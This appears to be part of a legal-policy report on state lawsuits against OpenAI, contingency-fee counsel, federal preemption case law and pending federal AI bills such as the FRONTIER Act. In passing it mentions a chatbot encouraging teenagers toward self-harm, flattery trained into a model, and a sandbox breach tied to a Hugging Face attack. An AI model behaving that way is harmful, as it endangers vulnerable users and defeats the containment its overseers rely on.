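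Private lawyers hired by states can charge very large fees. In 2024 Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion to settle a facial-recognition case, and the firm Keller Postman billed the state $97 million. Its contract entitled it to 11% of the settlement or four times its normal hourly charges, whichever was less. Bloomberg Law's *Keller Postman, McKool Smith Bill Texas $136 Million in Meta Win* (2024) reported that the firm had recorded about 28,000 hours, which works out at roughly $3,300 an hour before expenses.

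Those fees also give the lawyers a reason to prefer money to changes in the product. Under a formula like Keller Postman's, the firm would earn nothing from a settlement that made a chatbot safer but paid the state no money. In 2022 a coalition of 40 states settled with Google over location tracking for $392 million, and Google had to limit how it shared users' locations and report each year on its compliance. Texas did not join the coalition. It hired private lawyers and settled its own privacy cases in 2025 for $1.38 billion, in a deal that Google said placed no new restrictions on its practices. Critics of contingency fees would expect this difference, though the cases were not identical and the fees may not explain it.

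The same question now arises with AI. Keller Postman's *Florida Files First-in-the-Nation Lawsuit Against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced that the firm is outside counsel in Florida's case, and one of its founders, Ashley Keller, also represents Texas against OpenAI. Both states have asked for sweeping changes to how the company operates. The question will become a practical one in settlement talks if OpenAI offers more money in return for fewer changes.

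States have good reason to use contingency fees, since they risk little if they lose, and a small state may have no other way to take on a company of OpenAI's size. Courts have accepted the practice with conditions. In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), part of the lead-paint litigation, California's Supreme Court allowed private lawyers to work for a share of the recovery as long as government lawyers kept control of the case, including any decision to settle.

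States can also limit contingency fees. Florida generally requires competitive bids and caps each fee at $50 million, while Texas has neither rule. This objection is specific to state lawsuits, because a 2007 executive order generally prohibits federal agencies from hiring lawyers on contingency. Legislatures could also follow Frazier's advice and pay for permanent staff. The $97 million that Keller Postman billed Texas would pay 48 technologists $200,000 a year for ten years.

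## Would a federal AI statute replace these lawsuits or preserve them?

Congress could end many of the cases against OpenAI with one sentence in a federal statute, but none of the main AI bills with published text contains one. They would mostly stop states from writing certain rules for AI developers while leaving consumer-protection and tort law in place. Still, the exact wording matters a great deal, because the Supreme Court once barred an injured driver's lawsuit despite a federal statute that seemed to protect it.

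### How wording decides who can sue

A federal AI statute could preempt state claims expressly or by implication, and one of the main cases on express wording is about cigarettes.

Rose Cipollone smoked for about forty years and died of lung cancer in 1984. The outcome of her family's case, *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), depended on a change in the wording of a federal cigarette law. The 1965 version stopped states from requiring any health "statement" in cigarette advertising, which the Court read as covering rules from legislatures and agencies but not damages from a jury. In 1969 Congress broadened the ban to any "requirement or prohibition" under state law based on smoking and health. Six justices agreed that a damages award can be a requirement, because a company that has to pay for doing something will usually stop doing it. The family could therefore no longer claim that advertising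 after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings, but they could still claim that the companies had lied or broken an express promise.

The difference between warning and lying later decided two cases about state consumer-protection statutes. In *Lorillard v. Reilly* (2001), the Massachusetts attorney general used the state's statute to restrict cigarette advertising near schools, and the Court held that federal law barred the restrictions. In *Altria v. Good* (2008), smokers sued under Maine's statute over cigarettes sold as "light", and the Court let the suit continue because the duty not to deceive customers applies to every seller and is not specific to smoking. An attorney general who accuses OpenAI of making false safety claims is in much the same position as those smokers.

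*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery. Congress had barred states from imposing requirements on medical devices "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The patient's suit failed because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed that catheter's safety, in a process that averaged 1,200 hours per device, and the maker could not change the design without permission. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court had allowed a suit under the same clause over a pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared after a much quicker review, which mainly checked that the part resembled an older one.

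A federal licence for AI models could therefore limit injured people's ability to sue more than a federal reporting rule would. If Congress copied the medical-device clause and an agency approved each model, the developer could argue that a jury may not overrule the agency on the design. The licence might still be worthwhile if it prevented enough injuries.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a Vermont musician lost her forearm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug by a risky method. The FDA had approved the drug's label, and the maker argued that it could not both comply with FDA rules and give the stronger warning a Vermont jury required. The Supreme Court disagreed because FDA rules let the company strengthen a warning first and seek approval afterwards. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court barred similar claims against makers of generic drugs because they must copy the brand-name label.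 OpenAI is free to change ChatGPT at any time. Unless a federal agency takes that freedom away, a court is likely to reject the same defense from OpenAI, as the Court did in *Wyeth*.

*Geier v. American Honda* (2000) is the case that should worry plaintiffs most. Alexis Geier was seriously injured when her 1987 Honda, which had no airbag, hit a tree. The federal car-safety statute had a savings clause, under which obeying a federal standard did not exempt anyone from liability at common law (the judge-made law that includes most of tort). The Supreme Court still barred her claim, by five votes to four. The Department of Transportation had let car makers phase in several kinds of restraint, partly to find out which worked best, and a jury verdict that every car needed an airbag would have undermined that plan. The savings clause limited the statute's express ban on state standards, but it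 did not stop the Court from finding an implied conflict with federal law.

A federal decision not to regulate, by contrast, does not necessarily block state lawsuits. The Coast Guard considered requiring propeller guards on motorboats and decided against it, but in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) the Supreme Court unanimously let a widower sue over a boat engine that had no guard. An AI company is therefore unlikely to block a lawsuit by pointing out that Congress has considered AI safety rules and not passed them.

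### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025) describes it as a ban on enforcing state laws that specifically target AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The legal think tank LawAI thought it would have covered almost any state law regulating AI, though it acknowledged disagreement about the exact scope.

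Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then briefly agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium. It exempted state laws against unfair and deceptive practices, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. This condition would have given OpenAI a new defence in every attorney general's suit. An order to redesign ChatGPT is a burden, so the two sides would have had to argue about whether it was undue. Blackburn withdrew her support, and on July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

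Republicans tried again in November to add preemption to a bill, this time the annual defence bill. The National Association of Attorneys General sent congressional leaders a letter opposing preemption from 36 attorneys general of both parties, including those of some territories. They defended state laws on deepfakes, automated rent-setting and disclosure that a caller is an AI. Those laws are mostly AI-specific, so the attorneys general were protecting more than their power to use older statutes. Florida and Texas, which later asked judges for the broadest orders against OpenAI, did not sign. Congress left preemption out of the defence bill.

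President Trump instead signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to sue over state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states on that list, and asked for the FTC policy statement on preemption that Campbell and her colleagues objected to.

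An executive order directs federal officials but cannot repeal a state law. Only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress has given it, can preempt one. To block a state law, the Justice Department therefore has to persuade a judge that it violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. The order targets AI laws, and the lawyer Lena Kempe rightly argued in Bloomberg Law that it does not free companies from tort and consumer-fraud claims. The Justice Department could still side with a company in an individual case. If Massachusetts sued a lender over a biased model, for example, the department could file a brief arguing that the state was misusing its general anti-discrimination law.

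### What happened to Colorado's AI Act

The task force's first intervention was in Colorado. In 2024 the state passed a law requiring developers and users of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law would have taken effect on June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit on April 24. This was the department's first intervention in a challenge to a state's AI regulations, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

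The Justice Department argued that the law denied people equal protection. It objected that the law would require companies to prevent their products from unintentionally affecting people differently by race or sex, and that it exempted some discrimination intended to increase diversity.

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined the other two parties in asking the court to suspend the deadlines in the case. On April 27 a magistrate judge paused enforcement of the state's AI bias law until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). Colorado's legislature then replaced the law with SB 189, which Bullock (2026) describes in *Congress Should Do Something* as less onerous and friendlier to business.

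No reported ruling decided whether the original law was constitutional, so other courts have no precedent to follow. The suit was also only one reason for the change. On the day he signed the law, Governor Jared Polis had asked legislators to revise it, and they had already delayed it once.

The case does suggest that general law is harder to attack all at once. xAI could sue over a single statute before anyone enforced it. To get a whole statute struck down, a company generally has to show that most or all of the statute's applications are unconstitutional, which is almost impossible with a consumer-protection law that states also use against dishonest car dealers. OpenAI therefore has to fight each attorney general separately.

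But the Justice Department's equal-protection argument could also limit general laws if a court accepted it. The department mainly objected to liability for unintentional discrimination, which many older civil rights laws also impose. Massachusetts relied on such a law against Earnest, the student-loan company. The federal courts' orders against Paxton also show that a judge can stop one misuse of a consumer-protection statute and leave the rest of the statute in force.

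### What the bills would do to a lawsuit

The easiest way to compare the bills is by how each would affect an attorney general's suit under a UDAP statute and a family's negligence claim.

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products, which would settle one of the main arguments in *Garcia*. Injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government could then sue developers under federal law for careless design, inadequate warnings and dangerous defects. The bill would displace state law only where the two conflict, and would let states adopt stronger protections. State enforcement and tort lawsuits would therefore survive alongside the new federal claim. But adding the federal claim would give the company grounds to move the case to federal court, so an attorney general who wanted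 a local jury might leave it out, as Florida did with its federal privacy claim.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4, 2026. It would have put a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, lists what would have survived, including product liability claims, other common-law remedies, generally applicable laws, and laws about how companies deploy AI. In *The Great American AI Act* (2026), McGuireWoods accordingly told businesses that many of their legal risks would stay the same.

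Critics objected mainly to the draft's effect on AI-specific laws. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned a floor into a ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock expected courts to consider a state law's practical effect as well as the subjects it mentions. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), which concerned California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court treated the sales ban as a way of doing that. By the same reasoning, a state child-safety law that a chatbot company could satisfy only by retraining its model might count as regulating development.

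Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replied that Bullock had ignored the word "model". An age check or a parental alert is part of the product a company builds around a model, so a law requiring one would probably have survived. A ban on sycophancy is harder to classify because the flattery comes from how the company trained the model.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act and introduced it on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. They also narrowed the preemption. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by Trahan's office, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all limited to catastrophic risk: what developers must disclose, who must audit them and which incidents they must report. According to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary*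 (2026), the clause is aimed at the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Most of the current suits fall outside those areas. A claim that OpenAI lied about teenagers' safety does not concern catastrophic risk, and neither does the Raines' claim that ChatGPT's design was defective. The bill also has one savings clause for generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers and another for laws protecting minors.

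The court orders that some states want are less secure. Texas has asked a judge to let OpenAI release new models only after an outside evaluator approves them. The bill's definition of auditing covers any requirement to obtain approval before releasing a model, if it relates to catastrophic risk, and the ban applies to a state's "order" as well as its laws. OpenAI could therefore object that the bill bars the order. Texas could reply that its consumer-protection statute applies to everyone, and OpenAI could answer that the order itself would target an AI developer. Florida's request for guardrails approved by third parties and Arkansas's request for outside monitors would meet the same objection.

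California might do better with its suit over the Hugging Face attack. An order to seal the sandbox properly would not require OpenAI to make a disclosure, undergo an audit or file an incident report, so the bill's express ban would not apply. The ban would be more likely to cover an order for an independent expert to inspect the sandbox. Barring that inspection would be odd, because an injunction is much less useful if nobody checks whether the company obeys it.

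Negligence claims would probably survive, but the new bill protects them less explicitly than the June draft did. Unlike the summary of the June draft, the sponsors' summary of the new bill does not list common-law remedies separately. Citing *Cipollone*, OpenAI could argue that a verdict for failing to warn the public about a catastrophic danger is a "requirement" to disclose. The plaintiff's best answers would be that negligence law applies generally and that the duty to take reasonable care is not new.

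OpenAI could also rely on *Geier*. The savings clause begins "Nothing in this section", so it limits only the part of the bill that deals with state law. A developer could still claim an implied conflict with the rest. For example, the Commerce Department, which would write the detailed rules, might deliberately let developers choose between two ways of containing a model during tests. A jury verdict that one of them was careless might then interfere with the department's decision to allow both. Congress could reduce the risk by writing that nothing in the Act, or in any rule made under it, displaces common-law claims.

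The bill would clearly take away negligence claims against the auditors of AI developers. The largest developers would have to hire government-licensed auditors to assess how well they control catastrophic risks. If a disaster happened anyway, victims could sue the auditor only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The immunity may persuade more firms to become auditors, since no auditor could pay the damages from a pandemic. But it also removes a reason to be thorough for auditors, who are paid by the developers they assess.

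The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a dangerous model, which is close to what Florida wants a county judge to do. A provisional suspension could last up to 45 days, and violating one could cost $10 million a day. The company could ask for a hearing within the Commerce Department and could go to federal court once the suspension became final.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary, agreed that the preemption had become narrower but warned that the bill would displace state laws even though its own rules might not survive a court challenge. If a court struck down the federal rules but kept the preemption clause, developers would be bound by neither those rules nor the displaced state laws. The commentary also noted that the new bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections. Those protections matter to attorneys general because several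 of their complaints rely on insiders' accounts.

### Proposals without a published text

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require AI developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) wrote in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would also let the government block the release of some models and override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published the text, so it was unclear whether "state AI laws" would include a jury's verdict about an AI product.

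Two features of that plan could affect negligence claims in opposite ways. Courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of carelessness, so a federal duty of care could help plaintiffs. The government's power to block a model might help developers, who could argue, as Medtronic did, that the government had reviewed the design. That argument would be weak if the government had only decided not to object, since it would not have approved the design.

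On October 7, Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A third party could be someone who never used the model, such as a patient in a hospital that criminals used the model to hack. Trahan also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, so she evidently sees lawsuits as a complement to federal rules. Also on October 7, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a separate plan for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

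Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reported that they were preparing bills on independent testing, consumer protection and companies' liability. House Democrats plan to let stronger state laws stand, which would make the federal rules a minimum.

| Proposal | Attorney general's UDAP suit | Negligence claim | Status |
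|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Survives, with a new federal claim | Survives, with a new federal claim | Introduced September 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | Survives | Survives expressly | Draft from June 2026, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Survives, but some court orders might not | Probably survives, except against auditors | Sent to House committees in July 2026 |
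| Senate duty-of-care bill | Unknown | Unknown | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Probably unaffected | Easier for third parties | Draft from October 2026 |
| House Democrats' plans | Probably survives | Probably survives, perhaps strengthened | Planned for 2027 |

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026, and any it does not pass before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027 will expire. Democrats will then control the agenda, but Trump can veto bills, and his 2025 order called for federal law to override state AI laws. It would therefore be hard to enact either a statute that keeps every stronger state law or one that abolishes the existing lawsuits.

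AI companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump, the Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December that six of them had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord does not preempt state law, because it is not federal law. It might even help a state attorney general, who could sue a company for deceiving customers if it advertised its commitment to outside audits and then did not hire an auditor.

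### Federal rules that states enforce

The sponsors of the June draft compared its enforcement system to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). That law sets federal rules for children's data and lets state attorneys general enforce them in federal court. A state must normally notify the FTC before suing. If the FTC is already suing a company, a state may not bring its own federal suit over the same violation until that case ends.

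COPPA also bars state liability that is "inconsistent" with it. In *Jones v. Google* (2022), a federal appeals court held that a state claim over conduct COPPA forbids is not inconsistent. Parents could therefore sue under state law over COPPA violations, even though COPPA itself does not let private individuals sue. Florida is relying on much the same idea in its claim that OpenAI collected young children's data.

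The FRONTIER Act would work similarly. Attorneys general who opted in would receive developers' incident reports and audit findings, and could sue for up to $1 million per violation per day. A state could also use these reports in a UDAP suit by comparing what a company told the government with what it told the public.

But the bill gives the federal government more power over state cases than COPPA does. If the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, a state's earlier suit would stop too, and the state could resume it only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. An administration friendly to a developer could use this to pause a strong state case and then settle the federal one cheaply. The pause would apply only to suits under the federal Act, though, so a state that had also sued under its own consumer-protection law could continue with that claim.

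Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposed a different combination in a model bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball 2025). Developers would have to publish information about their safety practices, courts would continue to compensate people for actual injuries, and states would stop writing precautionary AI rules for three years. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* explains that the plan relies on "the existing and enduring institution of the common law". That is a reasonable bet for injuries like those in *Raine*, where a family can sue and a company can pay, but a poor one for a disaster that no company could pay for, since the bill would make developers publish a safety plan without requiring the plan to be good.

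### Should obeying the rules protect a company?

Developers often want protection from lawsuits in return for accepting new rules. Under ordinary tort law, compliance gives them little protection. A company that obeyed every safety statute can present that to the jury as evidence of care, but the jury can still decide that a reasonable company would have done more.

Under a partial defence, a court would presume that the company was careful unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Texas has a similar rule for products that meet mandatory federal safety standards. The standard must cover the risk that caused the injury, and the plaintiff can defeat the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate or that the company withheld information from the government. Colorado's original AI Act would also have given developers that followed its rules a presumption of reasonable care.

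If an AI statute made compliance a defence, it would be essential to limit that defence to the particular risk the compliance addressed. A developer might follow an excellent plan for preventing biological attacks and still release a chatbot that encourages teenagers to harm themselves. If compliance with the FRONTIER Act were a general defence, following that plan could defeat the Raines' claim.

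Under the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, a developer that published specified information about its model would generally be immune when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer made a mistake while using it, but the professional would remain responsible to the client. This makes some sense when the professional can check the model's answer, but it gives the developer less reason to fix errors that even a careful doctor would miss.

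From 1996 until 2024, Michigan generally gave drug companies a complete defence to product liability suits over FDA-approved medicines, unless the company had deceived or bribed the agency. The defence also blocked a suit by the state's attorney general, who sought to recover public money spent on Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck had withdrawn in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. A state appeals court dismissed the case against Merck in 2011, holding that it was really a product liability suit. A defence that Congress wrote with private plaintiffs in mind could likewise block a state attorney general's case against an AI company, unless the statute expressly said that the defence did not apply to state enforcement.
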